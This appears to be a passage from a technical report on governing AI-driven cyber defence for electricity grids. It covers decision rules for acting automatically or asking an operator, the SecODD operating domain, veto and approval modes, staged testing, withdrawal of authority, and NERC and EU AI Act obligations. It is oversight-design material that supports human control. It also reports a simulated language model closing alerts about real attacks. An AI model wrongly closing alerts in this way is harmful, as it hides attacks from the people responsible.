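Starting with the mildest response makes sense if there is time to try another when it fails. If each response takes 20 seconds to apply and check, the third one starts after 40 seconds, which is too late when the time to harm is 30 seconds. The score also leaves out the size of the harm, so a 1% chance of blacking out a city would rank ahead of a 5% chance of interrupting a contractor. The system should alert the operator when it applies the first response, because waiting until every automatic response has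 failed leaves the operator the least time to deal with the attack.

### Comparing human and automated recovery by cost

The matrix ranks automatic responses but doesn't compare them with what a person could do. Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran (2019), in *A Method to Choose Between Automation and Human Operators for Recovery Actions*, make that comparison in four steps. Engineers identify the most worrying attacks, list the recovery actions, estimate each action's cost and chance of success for a human and for an automated system, and choose the option with the lower risk. The risk of an outcome is its cost times its probability. In simplified form, the total is

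*R* = *C*(recovery) + (1 − *P*) × *C*(attack),

where *P* is the chance that the recovery succeeds.

Suppose a successful attack costs $10 million and a recovery costs $0.1 million. If an operator succeeds 70% of the time and an automated system 90%, the expected costs are $3.1 million and $1.1 million, so automation is much cheaper.

Both totals assume that there is an attack. Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran do not assign a probability to attacks because they think nobody can predict it well. That avoids a made-up number but leaves out false alarms. Suppose the single detector described earlier, whose alarms are right 0.1% of the time, triggers a countermeasure that costs $0.5 million when the alarm is false. Acting at once then costs about $0.5 million per alarm. Asking the operator costs about $0.05 million if the operator approves one wrongful action in ten, so asking is now much the better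 choice.

The method works better for repairing measurable damage. Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran illustrate it with a nuclear plant's spent fuel pool, which needs its cooling restored whether an attacker or a broken pump stopped it. The method is also meant for early system design, when changes are cheap. A utility could use it to decide whether automatic recovery is worth buying, then use the act-or-ask rule to decide when the system may recover automatically.

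### SecODD's operating domain and control states

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, take their central idea from self-driving cars. Regulators expect a car maker to define the roads and conditions in which the car may drive itself. SecODD applies the same idea to automated cyber defence through an operating domain, the written set of situations in which the system may act by itself:

domain ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses.

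Each permission therefore specifies a combination of response, asset, operating conditions and data sensitivity. In one worked example, the system may isolate computers during normal supervised operation if they don't run live services and hold no sensitive personal data. It may not cancel login credentials across the whole organisation. Listing assets and responses separately would be less safe, because permission to isolate a laptop could then become permission to isolate a server. For a grid, data sensitivity matters much less than the state of the network, so a utility could replace it with grid conditions, such as which lines are out of service.

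The domain can also widen temporarily. If there are strong signs of ransomware and a fresh check shows that the defending system is intact, that system may be allowed to isolate a live server that is normally off limits.

Within the domain, the system is in one of four control states:

| State | What the system may do | Nearest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | Advice or approval |
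| Reversible automated | Act, if staff can undo the action within a set time | Automatic |
| High-impact automated | Take drastic actions that someone authorised in advance, with a compulsory review afterwards | Automatic |
| Halt | Almost nothing | None |

Staff must be able to halt the system through at least two independent channels, so that an attacker who blocks one can't keep it running. SecODD has no separate state for veto mode.

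Kang and colleagues also turn human oversight into a number. The intervention probability is

*P*(int) = Pr[a qualified person overrides the action within *τ*],

given the control state and the moment in question, where *τ* is the time allowed. A utility can estimate it from drills and from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. If the right person answered within ten minutes in 38 of 40 daytime drills but only 26 of 40 at night, the estimates are 95% and 65%. The same countermeasure may then need one mode by day and another by night.

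The right value of *τ* depends on the countermeasure. If the system blocks a workstation, the operator can override it half an hour later and restore the contractor's access with little harm done. With load shedding, customers would already have been without power for that half hour, so *τ* has to end before the system acts.

After an incident, SecODD combines these pieces into a score for how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the system. The score rises if the action was outside the domain, if the intervention probability was low, or if the organisation had neglected a basic duty such as keeping tamper-evident logs. The weights are a policy choice, and the score does not set damages.

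### A false isolation, and what maintenance changes

In SecODD's false-isolation scenario, a critical server renames large numbers of files during a bulk data move that staff have approved. A system detects the renaming, which is typical of ransomware, and cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the server's account. The isolation interrupts a service that customers use.

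In the scenario, the logs are complete, a person can override the system in time and the rollback works. The isolation fails only the operating-domain test, because nobody had entered the data move as a time when the system must not act alone. Kang and colleagues propose that the system return to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They also propose requiring two independent signs of ransomware before the system isolates a server.

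A utility could have the same problem when engineers update the software in many substation controllers on one night. But switching the whole system back to advice mode during maintenance would help attackers, and the attack on the smaller Polish plant came at such a time. An attacker could read the maintenance calendar and wait for a maintenance night, or edit the calendar to add one. The system should therefore switch back to advice mode only for the devices, people and hours in the work order.

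Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD by working through this scenario and one other, both for security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers. They assigned the passes and failures by reasoning from the scenarios' assumptions, and didn't test the framework on a grid or measure it in a working centre. SecODD is therefore best used as a well-designed form for a utility to fill in.

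### Four questions for choosing a mode

None of the three methods covers everything a grid needs. The matrix omits the time that failed attempts take, the cost comparison omits false alarms, and SecODD leaves the size of its limits to the organisation.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) comes closer to a general rule. It sets the highest permitted level of automation from five properties: the consequence of a mistake, how easily someone can reverse the action, whether a person has time to review it, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can shape the inputs. When there is no time for review, the system may act within preset limits if the action is either reversible or independently checkable. Because either condition is enough, the rule would permit load shedding on a grid after a measured overload, which is how some remedial action schemes already work. However,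 the rule covers software security, and the paper leaves physical systems to be treated separately because actions on them are often impossible to reverse.

To assess the risk of physical harm, a utility can adapt a test from NERC's standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*. If one faulty component makes an ordinary scheme operate by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading outages, and keep voltages and equipment loads within their limits. A utility can apply the same test to its AI system by treating a wrong detection as the faulty component.

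These pieces fit together as four questions, asked in this order for each countermeasure:

1. Could one wrongful action, in the worst conditions the domain allows, fail the NERC test or do other harm the utility would never accept? If so, tighten the limits or keep the decision with a person.
2. Does the operator answer before the time to harm in at least nine drills out of ten? If so, use approval or veto mode, depending on what should follow when nobody answers.
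3. If the operator would be too late, does the act-or-ask rule favour acting, given the detector's measured false alarms? If so, use automatic mode.
4. If it doesn't, leave the emergency to relays and existing schemes, and look for a milder countermeasure or an earlier sign of the attack.

Advice mode is for countermeasures that depend on information or cooperation the system can't obtain, such as an agreement with a neighbouring grid company.

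### Six countermeasures at an invented utility

The example here is an invented utility with 40 substations and a peak demand of 900 MW. At night, one operator is on duty and the security analyst is at home, reachable by phone. One valley on its grid uses 100 MW. A hydro plant there normally supplies 80 MW of that but can produce 110 MW.

The time to harm in each row is counted from a particular sign. In the order of the table, the signs are unexplained settings changes, an altered canary file, a reading inconsistent with neighbouring ones, an intruder at a substation's gateway, an overloaded line after an attacker has opened the parallel one, and unexplained breaker openings in the neighbouring grid. The response time is the time within which operators or analysts responded in nine out of ten night drills.

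| Countermeasure | Time to harm | Human response time | Harm if wrong | Rollback time | Mode | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End a remote session | 5 min | 10 min | A contractor loses access, perhaps halfway through a settings change | 2 min | Automatic | Contractors only, five sessions an hour at most |
| Quarantine an engineering computer | 3 min | 15 min | Engineers can't reach controllers from it | 10 min | Automatic for 30 min, then the analyst decides | One of the two such computers at a time, never a SCADA server |
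| Reject a measurement | 4 min | 8 min | Automatic calculations lose a true reading | Seconds | Automatic | Two readings per substation at most, and the operator still sees them |
| Cut off a substation's communications | 20 min | 12 min | The operator can't see or control the substation | 2 min by a second link, 90 min by crew | Veto, with a 15 min delay | One substation at a time, only where the second link works, for 30 min |
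| Shed load | 15 min | 8 min | About 20,000 customers lose power | 30–60 min | Approval | 40 MW at most, from a list without hospitals |
| Island the valley | 30 min | 20 min | A fifth of the valley loses power at once, perhaps all of it | 30 min, or hours after a blackout | Advice | Only with the hydro plant running and the neighbouring control room informed |

The operator would be too late in the first three rows, so those countermeasures can only work in automatic mode. Ending a session passes the act-or-ask rule even with a poor detector. If a wrongful block costs $500, a successful attack costs $2 million, asking would fail 90% of the time and the operator approves one wrongful block in ten, the threshold is

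450 / (1,800,000 + 450) ≈ 0.025%.

An alarm that is right 0.1% of the time exceeds that threshold. The utility should still reduce false alarms, because with so many of them, contractors would soon look for a way around the system.

Some evidence suggests that automatic network responses can leave power equipment undisturbed. The Department of Energy's *Validation and Measuring Automated Response* reports little to no operational impact on the most sensitive equipment in an Idaho National Laboratory project that used a testbed provided by a utility. This result supports the mode in the first two rows, but a utility with older controllers should measure the effect on its own equipment.

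Rejecting a measurement can be automatic mainly because of the limits placed on it. The system removes the reading from the state estimator but leaves it on the operator's screen, marked as suspect. It must also check that the remaining readings are still enough to determine the grid's condition.

For the substation, a veto delay of 15 minutes leaves some margin after the operator's 12 minutes and before harm at 20 minutes. The timer that ends the block should run on the firewall inside the substation, so that it still works if the link is down.

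Load shedding and islanding can both do serious, irreversible harm, and a person usually has time to decide on either. Islanding stays in advice mode because the system can't determine what the neighbouring company is about to do. If that company is restoring its own lines, separation may be unnecessary or may make its recovery harder.

### What should happen when nobody answers

Approval and veto modes differ only when the operator stays silent, so the utility chooses between them by choosing a default. If nobody answers, asking always fails to stop an attack and never lets a wrongful action through. With *q* at 1 and *e* at 0, the act-or-ask rule becomes

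*pA* > (1 − *p*)*W*,

so the system should act when *p* is above *W*/(*A* + *W*). *A* should include only the harm that relays and existing schemes wouldn't prevent anyway.

For the substation, suppose an attack would cost $5 million and a wrongful disconnection on an ordinary day would cost $0.2 million. The threshold is 0.2/5.2, or about 4%. If alarms of this kind are right one time in five, they are above the threshold, so the system should use veto mode and cut the link unless someone objects.

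The AI system should not shed load if the operator hasn't answered. Direct measurements show the overload, and the invented utility already has a remedial action scheme that disconnects customers if the line stays overloaded. The AI system might make a better choice of which customers to disconnect, but that small gain doesn't justify letting it cut off 20,000 of them without the operator's approval. The joint guidance by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, recommends the same kind of fallback, with AI-enabled processes reverting to traditional automation or manual control when the AI fails.

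If the operator doesn't respond to a recommendation to island, the system should also take no action. A mistake could black out the valley for hours, and nobody would be nearby to restore power.

In the three automatic rows, the system has already acted by the time a lack of response matters. A contractor's session should stay closed until someone has confirmed who was using it, because the contractor has a strong reason to phone and waiting does little harm. The engineering computer should stay in quarantine after the 30 minutes, until the next shift at the latest, because the utility has a second engineering computer. If the block expired on its own, an attacker would only need to wait. A rejected measurement should return to the calculations once an independent source agrees with it. Otherwise it should stay out, and the next shift should get a task to inspect the sensor. Without that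 task, rejected readings could pile up for months until the estimator no longer had enough data.

The substation's block is different because the longer the operator cannot see the substation, the greater the harm. After 30 minutes, the firewall should let measurements through again but keep rejecting commands until someone decides whether to allow them. The operator can then see a fault but still needs the second link or a crew to switch anything.

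If the operator doesn't answer, the system should try to find out why. The operator may have seen the message and been too busy to reply, or the message may never have arrived. If the screen doesn't confirm delivery, the system should use another channel and call a second person. A communications failure during an alarm can itself be a sign of attack, as the disabled telephones were in Ukraine in 2015, but it is much weaker evidence in bad weather.

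The log needs separate entries for what a person decided and what the equipment did. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) gives the example of an approved block that fails because of a firewall error. If the screen shows only "approved", the operator may believe the substation is protected when it isn't.

### The same utility in a storm

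A storm slows the operator down and makes some mistakes far more expensive. Suppose it brings down lines across the region and doubles the human response times. Two of the six modes change:

| Countermeasure | Ordinary day | Storm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a remote session | Automatic | Automatic | An intruder needs no more time than before |
| Quarantine an engineering computer | Automatic for 30 min | Automatic for 30 min | The second computer is still available |
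| Reject a measurement | Automatic | Advice | Odd readings are more likely to be real faults |
| Cut off a substation's communications | Veto | Approval | The operator needs to see and switch the substation |
| Shed load | Approval | Approval | The existing scheme still covers a late answer |
| Island the valley | Advice | Advice | The valley may lose lines of its own |

Both changes give the system less authority, even though slower operators are normally a reason to automate more. For the measurement, this is because lightning and fallen trees produce many unusual but accurate readings, so a smaller share of the alarms is correct.

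For the substation, the reason is the cost of a mistake. If losing the ability to monitor it during a storm would cost $3 million, and a successful attack then would cost $8 million, the threshold for acting when the operator doesn't respond rises from about 4% to 3/11, or 27%. Alarms that are correct 20% of the time no longer meet that threshold.

This caution means that approval will often come too late, because the operator now needs 24 minutes to decide about the substation and the attack leaves only 20. The utility could station staff at its most important substations before the storm arrives. If the system cut the link, they could operate the breakers on site, so a mistake would do less harm. That could justify keeping veto mode at those substations.

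Planned maintenance changes a different row. Suppose a contractor has a work order to change settings at one substation between 1 and 4 a.m. False alarms about that contractor's session become more likely, but the work supervisor is awake, in touch with the contractor, and able to answer in three minutes. An attack would still leave five minutes to respond. For that session, the utility can switch from automatic mode to veto mode, which ends the session after four minutes unless the supervisor objects. Every other session stays in automatic mode, including one from the same contractor to a different substation.

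### Acting briefly while a person decides

The quarantine in the table combines two modes. The system acts at once, and a person then decides whether to continue the action. Van Bossuyt and O'Halloran left such mixed arrangements for future work, but the quantities in the act-or-ask rule are enough to compare them.

Suppose an alarm is right 48% of the time, the attack would cost $10 million, and a lasting quarantine of a large part of the network would cost $5 million if the alarm were false. The first 15 minutes account for $0.5 million of that. An operator asked to approve the quarantine answers too late in 20% of attacks, wrongly refuses in another 10%, and approves one in ten quarantines proposed on false alarms. A 15-minute quarantine gives even a slow operator time to answer.

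| Choice | Expected harm in $ million | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, without a time limit | 0.52 × 5 | $2.6 million |
| Ask and wait | 0.48 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.52 × 0.1 × 5 | $1.7 million |
| Act for 15 minutes and ask meanwhile | 0.48 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.52 × (0.5 + 0.1 × 4.5) | $0.97 million |

The brief quarantine is clearly best here because it avoids late answers and most of the harm from false alarms, but the operator could still cancel a correct quarantine. If a lasting mistake cost only $0.5 million, and its first 15 minutes $0.05 million, the chance to object would do more harm than good, because the brief quarantine would cost $0.53 million and acting without a time limit $0.26 million.

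Keeping a countermeasure brief limits its harm only if that harm grows with time. Disconnecting a steam turbine for one minute may do as much harm as disconnecting it for an hour, because the turbine takes a long time to restart.

Whatever the system does first, a person should still review the alerts it didn't act on. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated 73 attacks on a large fleet of data-centre computers. In one arrangement, staff reviewed every alert. In the other, a language model isolated whatever it confidently judged malicious, closed the alerts it judged benign, and left the rest to people.

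| | Staff review every alert | Model acts and closes alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 min | 8.9 min |
| Reviews by staff per day | 76 | 6 |

The model was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks, partly because it closed alerts about real attacks. Two of its 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, and a stricter confidence requirement reduced this only to 1.3 of 14. On a real network, where attacks are rarer, a much larger share of its actions would hit harmless activity.

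Canale didn't test an arrangement in which the model isolates suspects but closes no alerts. A grid utility should prefer this arrangement, even though it saves less staff time. The inventory should list closing an alert in its own row, because wrongly closing one can hide an attack from everyone.

### Preparing a countermeasure before approval

The system can prepare a countermeasure while the operator is still reading the alert, but leave the decision to them. It can load the firewall rule, test the second link, copy the logs and simulate the proposed switching using the current state of the grid. Once the operator approves, the countermeasure takes effect within seconds.

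Preparation can also make islanding itself much safer. The valley imports a fifth of its power, so after a sudden separation its frequency would initially fall by about 1 Hz per second, as in the earlier example. If the hydro plant raises its output from 80 to 98 MW beforehand, the valley imports only 2 MW, and the initial fall would be 0.1 Hz per second. The plant's governor can probably correct that before anyone loses power.

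Raising the output is a separate countermeasure and needs its own permission. It uses water and changes the flows on other lines. But if the alarm is false, the operator can lower the output again with little harm, so the utility could allow the increase in veto mode even though islanding stays in advice mode.

Preparation can also put pressure on the operator, because once the valley is ready to separate and the button to do it is on the screen, separation may look like the expected choice. The screen should therefore show, next to that button, how to reverse the preparation.

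### Authority granted in advance for an emergency

Some permissions make sense only while the utility has good reason to expect an attack. Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *REGARD*, draw on military rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force and have separate versions for peacetime and war. Their program, REGARD, checks every action a defence system plans against rules written by the organisation's own experts. Under these rules, some actions can go ahead automatically, some need a person's confirmation, and some are never allowed. Because the check comes between planning and execution, it still applies when the planning program makes a mistake. They demonstrated REGARD on a website and a network-management system.

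The invented utility could write emergency rules in the same way. For ten listed substations, cutting communications would change from veto to automatic mode. Islanding the valley would change from advice to approval mode, once both companies had agreed on the conditions. Load shedding would stay in approval mode because an emergency makes an attack more likely but doesn't make a mistaken disconnection less harmful.

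The higher chance of an attack justifies the change, as in the earlier example of a week when staff expected one. The emergency rules should therefore apply only while it is reasonable to expect an attack. The shift manager and the head of security could jointly declare an emergency for 12 hours, after which the ordinary rules would return unless both renewed it.

An attacker might try to provoke the declaration to make the defence quicker to act. The two managers should therefore have evidence beyond the detector's own alarms, such as an intruder's user account that staff have found or a warning from a neighbouring grid company.

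The utility must also decide in advance which rules apply when an emergency and a storm coincide. The emergency rules would let the system cut a substation's communications automatically, while the storm rules would require approval. Applying the stricter rule is safer, because the storm raises the cost of a mistake whatever the attacker is doing. The managers could make an exception for a substation with staff on site, who can keep operating it after the link is cut.

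## Testing, approving and withdrawing permission to act

A table of modes and limits rests on estimates, which the utility has to check before it gives the system any authority. The hypothetical utility lets its system end contractors' sessions automatically because it assumes that a wrongful block does little harm and that staff can undo it in two minutes. If undoing a block takes an hour, automatic mode may be the wrong choice. Engineers can test such assumptions in stages, starting where a mistake harms nobody.

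### From recorded data to limited automatic action

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, where a simple setup lets them try changes quickly, and then on realistic systems that aren't in service. The AI system should move into production for further testing only after sufficient tests on those systems. The guidance doesn't divide the production stage, where the risk is greatest, into steps. The sequence below therefore adds shadow mode, in which the AI system runs on live data and records what it would have done, and puts approval mode before automatic action.

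| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | How often the detector raises false alarms on past data | The effect of a countermeasure, because a recording doesn't react |
| Simulation | How the grid responds to a countermeasure in thousands of conditions | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether real devices carry out and undo the countermeasure in time | How the whole grid and its staff behave |
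| Shadow mode | How often the system would act wrongly on the utility's own grid | The harm of a wrongful action, or the share of attacks the system misses |
| Approval mode | Whether the countermeasure and its rollback work in service | What happens when nobody checks the decision |
| Limited automatic action | The real effects within tight limits | The effects outside those limits |

Recorded data is easy to use, but engineers should train the detector on older months and test it on newer ones. This avoids the overlap between training and test data that may have inflated HARMONIE's perfect score.

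In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real relays, controllers and firewalls to a simulated grid. This can reveal problems that a pure simulation would miss unless someone had thought to model them, such as an old controller dropping its connection when a firewall rule changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that virtual controllers can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. Virtual controllers are therefore better suited to testing a rule that blocks a laptop than one that opens a breaker.

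Shadow mode gives the best evidence about false alarms, but someone has to investigate each decision to learn whether it was wrong. If staff dismiss a real intrusion as a false alarm, they may "correct" the detector so that it ignores the next one. The record also becomes less realistic after each decision, because the system doesn't carry it out. If the system would have blocked the contractor's workstation at 3:10 a.m., for example, the workstation stays connected in shadow mode and may set off 20 more alarms that a real block would have prevented. Staff should count these as one incident.

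Moving a system from shadow mode to approval mode also creates a new way into the control equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access back in. A system in shadow mode can run on such a one-way feed, so an attacker who takes it over still can't use it to operate the equipment. Approval mode requires a path for the system's commands. Before opening that path, the utility should have testers attack it and should restrict it to the exact commands in the permission.

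Operators' answers in approval mode are useful evidence but don't settle whether the system was right, so an analyst should investigate a sample of approvals and refusals. The utility can start automatic action with contractors' sessions at a few less important substations, during hours when the analyst is at work. It should then add assets or hours, but not both at once, so that staff can tell which change caused a new problem.

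Each step needs approval from people who can refuse it. CISA and ASD's ACSC want senior leadership, OT and IT experts and cybersecurity teams involved in decisions about AI. The control-room manager should have a veto, because the control room has to deal with any mistaken action. Kang and colleagues require an independent evaluation that includes shadow-mode results and simulated attacks from within the utility's declared operating domain. The approval should state the software version, the known failures and an end date, after which the permission lapses unless someone renews it.

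### How long a clean record must last

The 3/*n* limit used earlier for false alarms comes from the chance of a clean record. If a system makes a wrongful decision with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, it makes none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

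The same reasoning applies to time. If a system makes *λ* wrongful decisions a year on average, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*λT*), and the upper bound on *λ* after *T* years without one is 3/*T*. Showing that the rate is below one a year therefore takes about three years without a wrongful decision.

Even a good system may fail such a test. A system that makes one wrongful decision every two years on average has a 22% chance of completing three years without one. At one every ten years, the chance is 74%. If the system makes one wrongful decision during the trial, the bound rises to about 4.7/*T*, so the utility would need a trial of nearly five years with no further mistakes.

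Some countermeasures need far less proof, because the act-or-ask rule allows more false alarms when mistakes do little harm. The next table applies the rule to three earlier examples, again assuming one attack a year and a 95% detection rate.

| Example | Acceptable false alarms a year | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| End a contractor's session, at $500 per mistake | About 3,800 | 7 hours |
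| Respond to the fast attack, at $0.5 million per mistake | About 6 | 6 months |
| Respond to the slow attack, at $0.5 million per mistake | About 0.4 | 7 years |

For ending sessions, seven hours would be enough in theory, but the utility should run shadow mode for at least a few months to cover more varied conditions. For the slow attack, seven years is longer than most suppliers will leave a model unchanged. The utility could leave the decision to a person, who usually has time to make it in a slow attack, or set tighter limits so that a mistake does less harm. If the limits cut that harm to a tenth, the clean record would need to last only about eight and a half months.

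A utility can't shorten the three years by pooling records from its own substations. The invented utility has 40, so one month of shadow mode gives 40 substation-months, or 3.3 substation-years. A month without a wrongful decision would show only that the rate is below about 0.9 per substation per year, which still allows about 36 a year across all 40. Six similar utilities could pool six months of records each to get three utility-years, but a storm or software fault that affects several of them at once would make the trials less independent.

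Software updates are a bigger obstacle because the record of an old version doesn't prove anything about a new one. If the utility has stored the inputs from shadow mode, engineers can run three years of them through the new version in much less time. This restores part of the evidence, as long as the developers haven't trained or tuned the new version on the same data.

### Why a clean record still needs planted attacks

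Staff have to plant attacks to find out how many a detector misses, because even an unplugged detector would go three years without a wrongful decision. If the detector catches all *n* planted attacks, the same 3/*n* limit applies to its miss rate for attacks of that kind. Supporting the 95% detection rate in the examples takes about 60 planted attacks if the detector misses none, or 93 if it misses one.

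The attacks planted for the test should differ from one another, because sixty copies of the same attack would reveal little more than one. They should include falsified measurements, attacks during maintenance, attempts to provoke a harmful countermeasure, and an intruder who uses stolen passwords for weeks, as happened near Kyiv in 2016. One group of testers should work without knowing how the detector functions, and another with full knowledge of it. Even then, the result applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones.

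On a live grid, testers can use a special account to log in at odd hours or scan the network, but they should send breaker commands only to test equipment. A drill can hide a real attack if staff assume every alert is part of the drill. Someone outside the control room should therefore keep a list of the testers' planned actions and check each alert against it.

Drills should also cover failures of the defence itself. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that adding AI to an OT network creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and that incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff can cut power to the detector, delay its data or fill its disk, then check whether the grid's ordinary automation takes over as planned.

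### When to withdraw authority

A system's permission to act should change when the evidence behind it no longer holds. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems but do not specify values for them.

| Trigger | How the utility notices | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A rollback fails or takes too long | Regular rehearsals | Suspend the countermeasure until a rehearsal succeeds |
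| Operators override too slowly | Times from drills and real alerts | Choose a mode that fits the measured times |
| The model drifts | Unusually many or few alarms | Return to approval mode and test on recent data |
| The grid changes | Planning and maintenance records | Repeat the simulations before restoring authority |
| The software changes | A new version number | Return the affected countermeasures to shadow mode |
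| The log has gaps | Missing test entries | Suspend automatic action |

Kang and colleagues suspend a system's authority to act if a rollback rehearsal fails or exceeds its time limit. They compare the time allowed for an override with the 95th percentile of response times, so that slow responses count even when some are quick. The invented utility waits 15 minutes for a veto before cutting off a substation, based on a response time of 12 minutes. If new drills showed a response time of 17 minutes, operators would often be too late to object. Approval mode would still work, though, because the attack leaves 20 minutes to respond.

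Drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data, can make false alarms either more or less frequent. Suppose a detector normally raises two false alarms a month, independently of each other. The chance of seven or more in a month is about 0.45%, so a month like that is a good reason to investigate. Three months with no alarms, when six are expected, are just as suspicious, with a chance of about 0.25%. The detector may have lost part of its data, as FirstEnergy's operators lost their alarms in 2003.

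Changes to the grid can invalidate a permission even if the software stays the same. An early draft of *Remedial Action Schemes* explains that every scheme is re-evaluated periodically because the grid's layout and operating conditions change. If a data centre adds 30 MW of demand to the invented utility's valley, the hydro plant's 110 MW can no longer supply the whole valley, so the permission to recommend islanding should end before the data centre opens.

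An attacker may also try to trigger a withdrawal. Flooding the network with odd traffic that looks like drift could switch the defence back to approval mode just before the real attack. The security analyst should be alerted if several triggers occur in a short time, and only a person should restore authority. For countermeasures that no operator can carry out in time, the utility also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on detection. For example, if its system is no longer allowed to quarantine engineering computers automatically, staff could leave those computers disconnected except during planned work.

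### American guidance and NERC's standard

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners advised limiting active AI control of OT without a human in the loop. According to the guidance's disclaimer, following it is voluntary and it does not override existing legal duties. A utility can therefore use automatic mode without breaching the guidance, but should record its reasons because a regulator may ask about them after an accident. The agencies also warn that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT.

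NERC's board adopted a standard for remedial action schemes in 2016, and FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved it under the Federal Power Act. The standard requires the owner of a new scheme to send a description to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area, before putting the scheme into service. The description includes the conditions the scheme responds to, its actions, and any technical studies. The coordinator has four months to review it unless the two agree on another schedule. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it to get approval.

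The requirements don't mention AI. A system that sheds load or opens transmission lines in response to a defined grid condition would probably count as a remedial action scheme, but one that blocks a laptop would not. It is less clear whether a machine-learning model's estimate that an attack is probably under way counts as a defined condition, so a utility should ask its coordinator before building a system that relies on one. NERC's separate Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover changes to many control-centre computers, so they may apply to a network countermeasure that needs no review as a remedial action scheme.

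Under *Remedial Action Schemes*, an owner needs a new review after changing the conditions a scheme monitors, its actions or its redundancy, or after changing its logic beyond correcting an existing error. Retraining a model may change its decisions in ways nobody can fully list, so it is safest to treat retraining as a change of logic. If each monthly update then needed four months of review, the model could never stay in service. The utility could instead freeze the model that triggers power measures and keep updating a separate detector that only gives advice.

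The standard's test for accidental operation, described earlier, assumes that a single component malfunctions. An attacker may cause an AI system to make several wrong decisions at once, so the system needs a harder test. Engineers should simulate every countermeasure that its total cap allows, all simultaneously and in the worst conditions of the operating domain.

NERC's deadlines also suit equipment that rarely changes. Owners have to test most schemes at least every six years, or every 12 years for those with limited impact. After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when expected, they have 120 days to help analyse what happened. If they find a deficiency, they have another six months to submit a plan for correcting it. The requirements don't oblige them to switch the scheme off in the meantime. On the day an AI system wrongly disconnects customers, the utility should suspend the system's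 permission to disconnect them.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those classed as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of electricity. According to the act's *Recital 55*, this is because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life.

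These duties don't apply yet because the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for electricity safety components. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared.

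The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system has a safety function if its provider, usually the company that develops it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only to improve performance or convenience does not qualify.

For a power grid, the hardest part is distinguishing safety from cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that draft European Commission guidelines exclude systems used solely for cybersecurity. The duties also apply only if the company using the system is a government-designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Most large grid companies are likely candidates for designation, but a small one may not be.

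The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't clearly separate high-risk software from other software. Software that monitors grid networks for intrusions and alerts security staff is not high-risk, provided that it operates independently of the systems that control the grid. Two other examples could describe the same product. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check, because then it only informs the decision.

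The table below applies these examples to the systems a utility might use. Every row except the first is an interpretation, and a utility would need legal advice on its own case.

| System | Probable class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Warns security staff of intrusions and is separate from OT | Not high-risk |
| Automatically ends suspicious remote sessions | Probably not high-risk, if it has no purpose beyond cybersecurity |
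| Cuts a substation's communications | Unclear, because it affects the operator's control of the grid |
| Sheds load or opens breakers to protect people or equipment | Probably high-risk |

Human oversight doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category, because it is one of the law's requirements for high-risk systems, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A supplier also can't avoid the duties for such systems with a general clause in the contract if its advertising promotes high-risk uses. A supplier that advertises a cybersecurity tool that also "keeps the grid stable" could therefore be subject to those duties.

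The guidelines aren't binding even in final form. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Both law firms explain that older systems are exempt unless someone significantly changes their design, but McCann FitzGerald counts systems in use before 2 December 2027 as old and ADVANT Nctm only those in use before 2 August 2026. Both wrote before the final text of the amendments appeared, so a utility should check the date in that text. McCann FitzGerald adds that public authorities must make even their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, which could matter to a city-owned utility.

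A system classed as high-risk under the European Union's AI Act could still run in automatic mode. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing it be able to ignore, override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state, but not that they approve each action beforehand. The utility has to define that safe state for each countermeasure. For a substation that the system has cut off, it could be the partial block described earlier, which lets only measurements through.

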